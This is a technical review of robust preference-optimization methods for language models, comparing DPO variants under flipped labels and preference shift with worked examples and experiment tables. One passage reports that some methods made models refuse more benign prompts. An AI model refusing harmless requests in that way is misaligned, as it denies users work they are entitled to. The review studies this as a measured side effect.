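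With hard labels, q is 1 for the chosen response, and the adversary can only lower it. On pairs with a positive margin, the penalty is δm, which makes the loss identical to label smoothing with a flip rate of δ. On pairs with a negative margin, lowering it would reduce the loss, so the adversary leaves the label unchanged and the loss is the same as in plain DPO. In the four-pair example with δ = 0.1, the pair at −2 keeps its weight of 0.88, and its share rises from 52% to 55%. This form of robustness therefore doesn't reduce the pair's influence if its label is flipped.

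The published method limits the adversary by the chi-squared divergence:

(p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] ≤ ρ

The largest allowed change is therefore δ = √(ρq(1 − q)), capped to keep p between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.1, δ is 0.16 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90% preference. For a hard label, δ is zero and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. A developer who has only hard labels can replace 1 with a slightly lower number, such as 0.9, but every pair then has the same δ, so the method cannot single out the ambiguous ones.

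DPO-PRO is therefore most useful when the developer has a graded estimate of q. The paper suggests averaging several raters' votes, querying a language model judge repeatedly, reading the judge's answer probabilities, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Most of these measure a model's uncertainty instead of human uncertainty. A judge that always makes the same mistake gives a q near 0 or 1, so the adversary can barely correct the mistake.

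### DPO-PRO's results with reversed preferences

The main experiment trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model called Eurus-7B supplied the true preference probabilities q*. The team then mixed each probability with its reverse, so that q = (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*), with α at 0, 0.3 or 0.6. Eurus-7B also compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, as did GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the win rates from both judges, in percent.

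| Method | Eurus, α = 0 | Eurus, α = 0.3 | Eurus, α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

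At α = 0.3, plain DPO and Dr. DPO both have higher win rates than all three versions of DPO-PRO, although the paper states that DPO-PRO beats the other methods on the reward model's measures at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO leads only at α = 0.6.

At that setting, most preferences are reversed. A 90% preference for A becomes a 42% preference, so a model that fits the data learns to favor B. Every value of q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so with ρ = 0.1 the adversary can move any of them past 0.5. The best margin is then zero for every pair, which is where training starts. DPO-PRO does better here because it learns very little from misleading data. Its win rate should be close to that of the model before preference training, a useful comparison that the results don't include.

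This caution lowers performance when the data are good. At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats any preference weaker than 65% as a tie. With α = 0.3, the mixed value of q passes that threshold only when the true preference exceeds 88%. This fits the low scores for ρ = 0.1 in the first two columns for each judge.

The comparison with Dr. DPO is also uncertain. In the appendix, Dr. DPO's loss has positive exponents, which would make it the same as KLDPO's loss. Dr. DPO did better at α = 0.3 and worse at α = 0.6, which fits the optimistic version better, since favoring the majority label helps only when the majority is right. But the batch size was 2, and Dr. DPO reweights very little in batches that small.

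A second experiment used a public health program run by ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone and can make only a limited number of live calls. The team trained Llama 3 8B to write formulas for choosing whom to call, given a goal such as prioritizing young mothers with low incomes. To estimate q, they had a language model judge compare each pair of formulas ten times. Without added noise, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At α = 0.3, the order reversed, with 45.0% for plain DPO, 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 63.9% for DPO-PRO.

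DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 points when the training preferences became noisier. The theory does not predict this rise, because noise moves q toward 0.5 and leaves DPO-PRO less to learn. The result is probably due to large differences between training runs or a small evaluation, so it is weak evidence for either method.

### CompassDPO: controlling the direction and size of updates

CompassDPO changes both the labels and the weights, using only the margins and losses within each batch. To motivate this, *CompassDPO* reports that over three passes through the data with plain DPO, a growing share of each batch's gradient came from a few pairs, while validation accuracy stopped improving or fell. The two trends may have a common cause, such as memorization, so the measurement does not prove that the concentration hurt accuracy.

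The first mechanism, directional control, mixes the loss for each label with the loss for its reverse:

(1 − w) L(m) + w L(−m)

CompassDPO applies label smoothing with a separate flip rate w for each pair. To choose w, it computes how much reversing each pair's label would reduce that pair's loss, which is −m, and replaces negative values with zero. It turns these scores into shares with sparsemax, a function that sets low shares to exactly zero. It then multiplies the shares by 0.3 times the batch size and caps each w at 1, so w averages at most 0.3 across the batch.

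In the four-pair example, the pair at −2 receives the whole allocation and its w reaches 1, so CompassDPO completely reverses that label rather than softening it. It can do the same to several labels in a larger batch. As written, the rule would also spread the 30% evenly over a batch with no negative margins, although the paper says most pairs receive no mixing.

Margins carry little information early on, so directional control starts only after 30% of the training steps. Removing this delay clearly hurt performance.

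The second mechanism, magnitude control, pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile toward that threshold. With the threshold held fixed, a pair whose loss moves a fraction λ of the way keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its gradient. λ is larger for losses further above the threshold and for batches with more negative margins. The next table applies the published settings to the four-pair example, treated as a single batch.

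| Margin m | Plain DPO | CompassDPO, first 30% of steps | CompassDPO, later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| +1 | 16% | 30% | 57% |
| 0 | 29% | 56% | 8% |
| −2 | 52% | 8% | 25%, toward the rejected response |

In the first phase, magnitude control cuts the share of the pair at −2 from 52% to 8%. In the second phase, the pair with the reversed label has a low loss, so the pair at zero has the highest loss in the batch and loses most of its gradient instead. A batch of four exaggerates these effects. If the excess loss were spread evenly over the top 30% of a large batch with similar margins, each of those pairs would still keep about a quarter of its gradient.

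CompassDPO's stated aim is to preserve hard pairs, but it is closer to the methods that lower their weight. Although it keeps some gradient from pairs with high losses, it trains the model against the labels that conflict most with the model's ranking of the responses. It is as likely to reverse a correct label from a rare kind of user as an incorrect label with the same margin.

### CompassDPO with up to 30% of labels flipped

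In the label-flip tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, the team trained Pythia-2.8B with each method for one pass through about 27,000 pairs. The win rate is the share of the trained model's answers that GPT-4.1 mini judged safer than the dataset's chosen responses. The team also used MD-Judge, a model trained to detect unsafe text, to measure how often the trained model answered harmful prompts unsafely.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 10% | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 30% | Unsafe answers, 0% | Unsafe answers, 30% |
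|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO performs best at every flip rate, and Dr. DPO is far ahead of the remaining methods. When 30% of the labels are flipped, CompassDPO's 10-point lead over Dr. DPO on unsafe answers is well beyond sampling error, given the 798 harmful prompts tested. Its lead of 2 to 3 points in win rate is less certain because the team reports no repeated training runs for this test.

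The win rates do not show that CompassDPO, cDPO or rDPO tolerates flips better than plain DPO. As flips rise from 0% to 30%, the win rate falls by 2.4 points for plain DPO, 2.6 for cDPO, 3.6 for rDPO, 4.5 for Dr. DPO and 4.8 for CompassDPO. Plain DPO had less room to fall, though, because its win rate was never far above the supervised fine-tuned model's 41.1%. CompassDPO's win rate is about 16 points higher than plain DPO's before any flips and 13 points higher at 30%, so most of its advantage comes from something other than tolerance of flips. On unsafe answers, cDPO and rDPO do get worse more slowly than plain DPO, as the paper claims.

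Results without added flips on three larger models suggest that this source is stronger learned preferences. With Qwen2.5-7B, the win rates were 67.7% for cDPO, 75.8% for plain DPO, 82.7% for rDPO, 88.9% for Dr. DPO and 90.2% for CompassDPO. The order was the same with Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. From cDPO to Dr. DPO, each successive method makes the learned preferences stronger. CompassDPO also reinforces the model's existing preferences when it reverses labels. Stronger preferences help when a dataset mostly rewards one kind of behavior, much as they did in summarization.

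Stronger conviction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B refused more benign but difficult prompts after CompassDPO than after plain DPO, but fewer than after Dr. DPO. The safety scores in the table don't count these refusals as errors.

The most useful test of whether to keep hard pairs compared CompassDPO with a version that removes the high-loss part of each batch entirely. Removal made Llama-3.2-3B slightly safer on harmful prompts, but it also lowered the model's scores on MT-Bench and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and made it refuse benign prompts more often. Some high-loss pairs therefore seem to have been worth keeping, even at reduced weight, but the test does not show whether those pairs reflected rare preferences or were simply difficult.

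## Two meanings of "robust", and why the pairs alone cannot choose between them

Two separate fields use the word "robust" for different problems. Robust statistics aims to recover the clean distribution behind corrupted data, while distributionally robust optimization assumes the training data is sound and guards against a later shift in distribution. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, call these "fundamentally different philosophies". The two approaches treat the points that a model fits worst in opposite ways.

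### Who moves last

Blanchet and colleagues describe both problems as games between a statistician and an adversary. In distributionally robust optimization, the statistician chooses a model before the adversary chooses the environment. The statistician cannot learn that choice from the data, and so minimizes the largest possible loss. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts the data first. The statistician moves last and can try to undo the damage, which makes some optimism reasonable. One strategy is to minimize the smallest loss among all the distributions the data might have had before the corruption.

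Suppose we want to summarize the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 with one number, using squared distance as the loss. Equal weights give the mean, 22. Guarding against the worst case means minimizing the largest distance, which gives the midpoint of the extremes, 50.5. The optimistic answer uses the weights that make the loss smallest, so it depends on which weights are allowed. Blanchet and colleagues cite Jiang and Xie's rule that the reciprocals of the n weights must add up to n². For any guess, the best weights are then inversely proportional to the points' distances from the guess, and the weighted loss equals the square of the average distance. The median minimizes that average, so the optimistic answer is 3.

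If the 100 is a typing error, 3 is a good summary. If it is a real reading from conditions that may become common, 3 is off by 97, while 50.5 is within 49.5 of every reading. In robust statistics, the breakdown point measures resistance to errors. It is the smallest corrupted fraction of the data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. One bad value out of n can do this to the mean, but about half the values must be bad to do it to the median.

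Optimism also has a theoretical guarantee. Blanchet and colleagues give a theorem showing that an optimistic estimator of the mean achieves the best possible error rate when the clean data have thin tails. The estimator considers only distributions whose mean barely changes when a small share of the points is removed, and its search radius depends on the contamination rate. The guarantee therefore requires some knowledge of the clean data and of how much of the data is corrupted.

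### Optimism about data that are correct

Optimistic weighting can also be useful when the data are correct. In *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, Jiang and Xie distinguish outliers caused by faulty measurement from real scenarios in which some decisions lead to extreme losses, and focus on the latter. For example, a warehouse may be unable to meet demand after an extreme disruption. If the planner assigns that failure an infinite loss, no plan is acceptable. Giving the scenario less weight makes the problem solvable again, but the planner must accept failure in that rare case.

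Their framework also includes least trimmed squares, a regression method that keeps only the k points with the smallest squared errors. ROPO's filter similarly keeps the pairs with the lowest DPO losses. When such a filter removes a label from a rare kind of user instead of a flipped label, the developer has in effect chosen not to serve that user.

Jiang and Xie also combine both kinds of robustness, treating high-loss scenarios optimistically inside a worst-case treatment of sampling error. The combined method's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but they warn against making the worst-case part too pessimistic.

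### One parameter with two signs

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put both directions into one formula. They replace the average of N losses by

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t lᵢ)]

where t is a number called the tilt. The gradient gives each example a weight proportional to exp(t lᵢ). At t = 0 all weights are equal, a positive t raises the weight of examples with high losses, and a negative t lowers it. With t = 1/τ, this is KLDPO's objective at a fixed temperature. With t = −1/β′, it is the Dr. DPO loss.

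For a class of models that includes logistic regression, Li, Beirami and colleagues prove that increasing a positive tilt never raises the largest loss and never lowers the average loss. A developer who chooses a positive tilt may therefore give up some average performance to improve the worst case.

They use negative tilts for noisy data. In one test, they predicted the activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training targets with random numbers. Ordinary training had an error of 2.83 on clean test data, and a tilt of −2 reduced it to 1.10, close to the 1.07 from training without the corrupted examples. But the researchers had added the errors themselves and knew that high losses were a sign of them. They caution that ignoring outliers may be wrong if there is reason to think the outliers matter. They use positive tilts for fairness between groups, so the sign depends on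 the purpose of the task.

### Every method on the same four pairs

The table shows how each method divides its total gradient weight among the four pairs, with methods ordered by the share they give to the pair at −2. "Down" marks a push that lowers the margin. The row for Selective DPO assumes that held-out losses rank the pairs in the same order as their margins. WDPO is absent because it does not reweight pairs by their losses.

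| Method and setting | +3 | +1 | 0 | −2 | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 1% | 4% | 11% | 84% | Changed preferences |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.4% | 11% | 21% | 67% | Unfamiliar prompts |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 4%, down | 12% | 29% | 56% | Flipped labels |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 3%, down | 11% | 31% | 55% | Uncertain preferences |
| Plain DPO | 3% | 16% | 29% | 52% | Sound data, no change |
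| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 3% | 18% | 31% | 48% | Reinforcing correct rankings |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 8% | 18% | 28% | 46% | Flipped labels |
| Exact likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 4% | 21% | 36% | 39% | Flipped labels |
| CompassDPO, later steps | 10% | 57% | 8% | 25%, down | Errors and hard pairs |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 7% | 30% | 40% | 23% | Flipped labels |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 8% | 33% | 42% | 18% | Flipped labels |
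| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 2% | 34% | 55% | 10% | Flipped labels |
| CompassDPO, first 30% of steps | 5% | 30% | 56% | 8% | Errors and hard pairs |
| ROPO with filter | 9% | 39% | 52% | 0% | Flipped labels |
| DORO, discard one, then worst two | 0% | 35% | 65% | 0% | Errors and rare groups |
| Selective DPO, easiest half | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0% | Pairs too hard for the model |

Among the methods intended for flipped labels, the share of the pair at −2 ranges from 56% to zero, so a method's purpose does not reliably predict how it treats hard pairs. The weights do not reliably predict where training ends, either. rDPO and Dr. DPO give the last pair very different shares, but a simpler example shows that they can reach the same final answer.

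### Ninety labels for A and ten for B

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses to a prompt, and 90 choose A while 10 choose B. Let p be the model's probability that a rater prefers A. Each label for A has the loss −log p, and each label for B has the loss −log(1 − p). If the model can represent any p and trains on all 100 labels in one batch, then under each method p converges to the value that minimizes that method's objective.

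Plain DPO minimizes −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p). The derivative is zero when 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.90, the share of labels for A.

KLDPO at τ = 1 minimizes the logarithm of the average of exp(loss), which is

log[0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/p² = 0.1/(1 − p)². The odds p/(1 − p) are then √9 = 3, so p = 0.75. At that point the worst-case weights also give 75% to the labels for A and 25% to those for B, so the model fits a population in which supporters of B are 2.5 times as common as in the data.

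cDPO at ε = 0.1 treats each label as 90% itself and 10% its reverse. The effective share for A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and p takes that value.

rDPO subtracts the expected effect of flips. The coefficient of −log p in its average loss is (0.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 1, and the coefficient of −log(1 − p) is zero. What remains is −log p, which is smallest at p = 1. At a flip rate of 10%, a unanimous preference for A would produce exactly this split.

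Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 minimizes the negative logarithm of the average probability of a label:

−log[0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] = −log(0.1 + 0.8p)

This also falls all the way to p = 1. Dr. DPO would give the same answer for a 60/40 split, but rDPO at ε = 0.1 would give 63%.

For any tilt t above −1, the fitted odds are 9^(1/(1 + t)). The odds are 9 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1. They fall toward 1 (even odds) as t increases and grow without limit as t approaches −1.

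The ten labels for B have at least two possible explanations. They may be errors by people who prefer A, in which case the right probability is 1. Or they may come from users who want B and who may make up half the population after the model's release, in which case the right probability is 0.5. The table gives the average loss in both cases.

| Method | Fitted p | Loss if the ten labels are errors | Loss if half of future users prefer B |
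|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |

Like KLDPO, cDPO does worse than plain DPO if the labels are errors and better if the population changes. If the ten users are real but the population stays the same, plain DPO's 0.90 is right.

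A model with a lower p can still write A almost every time. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of A over B from the reference model, so at β = 0.1 a fitted probability of 75% multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A probability of 90% multiplies them by about 3.5 billion. Unless the reference model strongly favored B, both models will nearly always write A. KLDPO predicts the votes of a mixed population better, but it doesn't by itself make the model give B to the people who want it.

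### In which sense Dr. DPO is robust

Dr. DPO fits the robust-statistics meaning well. It looks for a favorable reweighting of data that may contain errors, which is the strategy Blanchet and colleagues describe for a statistician who moves last. It tolerates random flips at β′ = 1, and it was more accurate than the other methods at every flip rate Wu and colleagues tested. With 40% of labels flipped, its KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96, compared with 8.32 for plain DPO, so its higher win rate did not come from moving further from the reference.

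Wu and colleagues even interpret the method this way when discussing their theorem. They suggest thinking of the reweighted distribution as the "ideal" one, which ranks every pair correctly. That makes it a clean distribution to recover rather than a threat to guard against.

The claim fails for the other meaning of "robust". If half of future users prefer B, the fitted probability of 1 is the worst choice that doesn't favor B. Xu and colleagues correctly note that Dr. DPO "does not address distribution shift", but its weights also make the model less prepared for a shift than plain DPO does. The wording in the Dr. DPO paper makes this hard to see. Wu and colleagues call the favorable weights a worst-case distribution, and they describe β′ = 0.5 as conservative and β′ = 2 as risk-tolerant. Describing the settings this way makes sense if the risk is a flipped label, but β′ = 0.5 is the riskier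 setting if the risk is a change in users.

KLDPO has the opposite limitation. Xu and colleagues list noisy and inconsistent feedback among the reasons preference training is fragile, but their method addresses only preference shift. In the example, KLDPO has the highest loss of the five methods if the ten labels are errors.

### Why the labels cannot settle it

A training method that uses only these 100 labels must produce the same p whether the ten are errors or real preferences, because its input is the same. No value of p is right in both cases. The best compromise is 0.80. Its loss is 0.22 above the lowest possible in each case, and any other value has a higher loss in at least one case. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers, where identical data could contain either a real minority or corrupted examples.

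Choosing p therefore requires a belief about where the labels came from. If the two explanations are the only ones, and the developer thinks the ten labels are errors with probability w, the best p is the expected future share of raters who prefer A, which is w + (1 − w)/2. Each method's p therefore corresponds to a value of w, whether or not the developer holds that belief. Plain DPO's 0.90 corresponds to w = 80%, cDPO's 0.82 to 64%, KLDPO's 0.75 to 50%, and the answer of rDPO and Dr. DPO to certainty that the ten labels are errors.

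Held-out labels from the same source do not help either. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate is known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. But new labels from similar raters would also split about 90 to 10, so the held-out DPO loss would be lowest at p = 0.90 in both cases. Tuning ε, τ or β′ by that loss would therefore select plain DPO. Win rates from an outside judge add information, but only about what that judge prefers.

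### More raters, or different ones

Under either explanation, asking another 900 people would bring the totals to about 900 labels for A and 100 for B. In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persists as more ratings are collected. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski for this finding and for their conclusion that noise alone could not explain it. Persistence alone would not justify that conclusion, because raters who make mistakes at a steady rate also keep disagreeing.

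Labels on other comparisons can help, though. If every label flips with probability 10%, agreement cannot average more than 90% even on the clearest pair. If raters agree 99% of the time on some pairs, a uniform flip rate can be no higher than 1%, and the chance of ten or more flips among 100 labels is less than one in a million. The labels for B would then need another explanation, such as real preferences or a pair that is unusually easy to misread.

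Knowing who the raters are also helps. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts for each comparison. If everyone had the same preference and each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, both crowdworkers would side against both experts in only about 5% of comparisons (2 × 0.2² × 0.8²). A much higher rate would mean that the two groups apply different standards. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between the groups on individual comparisons, which rankings of a small number of models tend to hide. This is evidence against purely random errors, but it doesn't show which group a model should follow.

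Group membership can even determine the direction of reweighting. Li, Beirami and colleagues extend their method by applying one tilt to the examples within each group and another to the groups' losses. With a tilt of −1 within groups and +1 between them, the fitted probability of A is 1 if the ten labels for B are spread evenly, so that every group splits 90 to 10. It is 0.75 if one group of ten people gave all ten labels and everyone else chose A, although the settings and totals are the same. The result would also be 0.75 if that group had misunderstood the instructions and did not really prefer B.

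### Asking the same people again

A more direct test is to ask the ten raters who chose B to choose again. If they prefer A and slip 10% of the time, each has a 10% chance of choosing B again. If they really prefer B and slip equally often, the chance is 90%. If three of them are asked and all choose B again, that result is 729 times as likely under real preferences as under random slips. The test assumes that the raters are not repeating a remembered answer, and it cannot detect a misunderstanding that they repeat.

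Such tests are unlikely to identify a clear set of bad raters to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied on similar items, relative to a random baseline for that person. Most annotators were more consistent than their baseline, but no gap in the scores separated reliable annotators from unreliable ones. Repeated labels are therefore more useful for estimating how much to trust each rater than for deciding whom to exclude.

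### Audits and other evidence

A developer could audit the pairs whose labels the model contradicts by drawing 100 of them at random and having careful reviewers check them. If 30 labels were clearly wrong, the error rate among such pairs would probably be between about 21% and 39%. That would support moderately lowering their weight, but not removing or reversing all of them. An error rate for the whole dataset is less informative, because a 10% rate could mean that errors are spread evenly or concentrated in the hardest pairs.

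Audits work best when a label can be objectively wrong. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that experts rating the safety of responses disagreed because they applied different professional frameworks and values. More careful reviewing would not remove that kind of disagreement. The paper contrasts this result with DICES, a dataset in which demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety. A developer who recorded only reviewers' age, gender and nationality could therefore miss the differences in framework and values that divide experts.

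How people read the responses might reveal some labeling errors without a second round of labeling. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset of mouse movements recorded while annotators read and compared two responses. The recordings are meant to help separate real differences of opinion from low confidence and careless work, but the evidence so far is limited. Annotators reread their chosen response more often, but reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement, so skipped text is not yet a usable sign of a flipped label.

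Most of these checks need records that datasets rarely keep. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing each annotator's preferences, but acknowledges that real variation is still hard to tell from error in practice. It also points out that a choice between two responses hides ties, which individual ratings on a scale would preserve. Even for well-known datasets, it can be unclear which records exist. The same paper says an update to HelpSteer2 added individual annotations to what had been averages, whereas *Whose Gold?* still describes the dataset as having only aggregated scores. PRISM identifies its participants, but each conversation has only one, so it can show how consistent a person is but not whether two people disagree about the same response.
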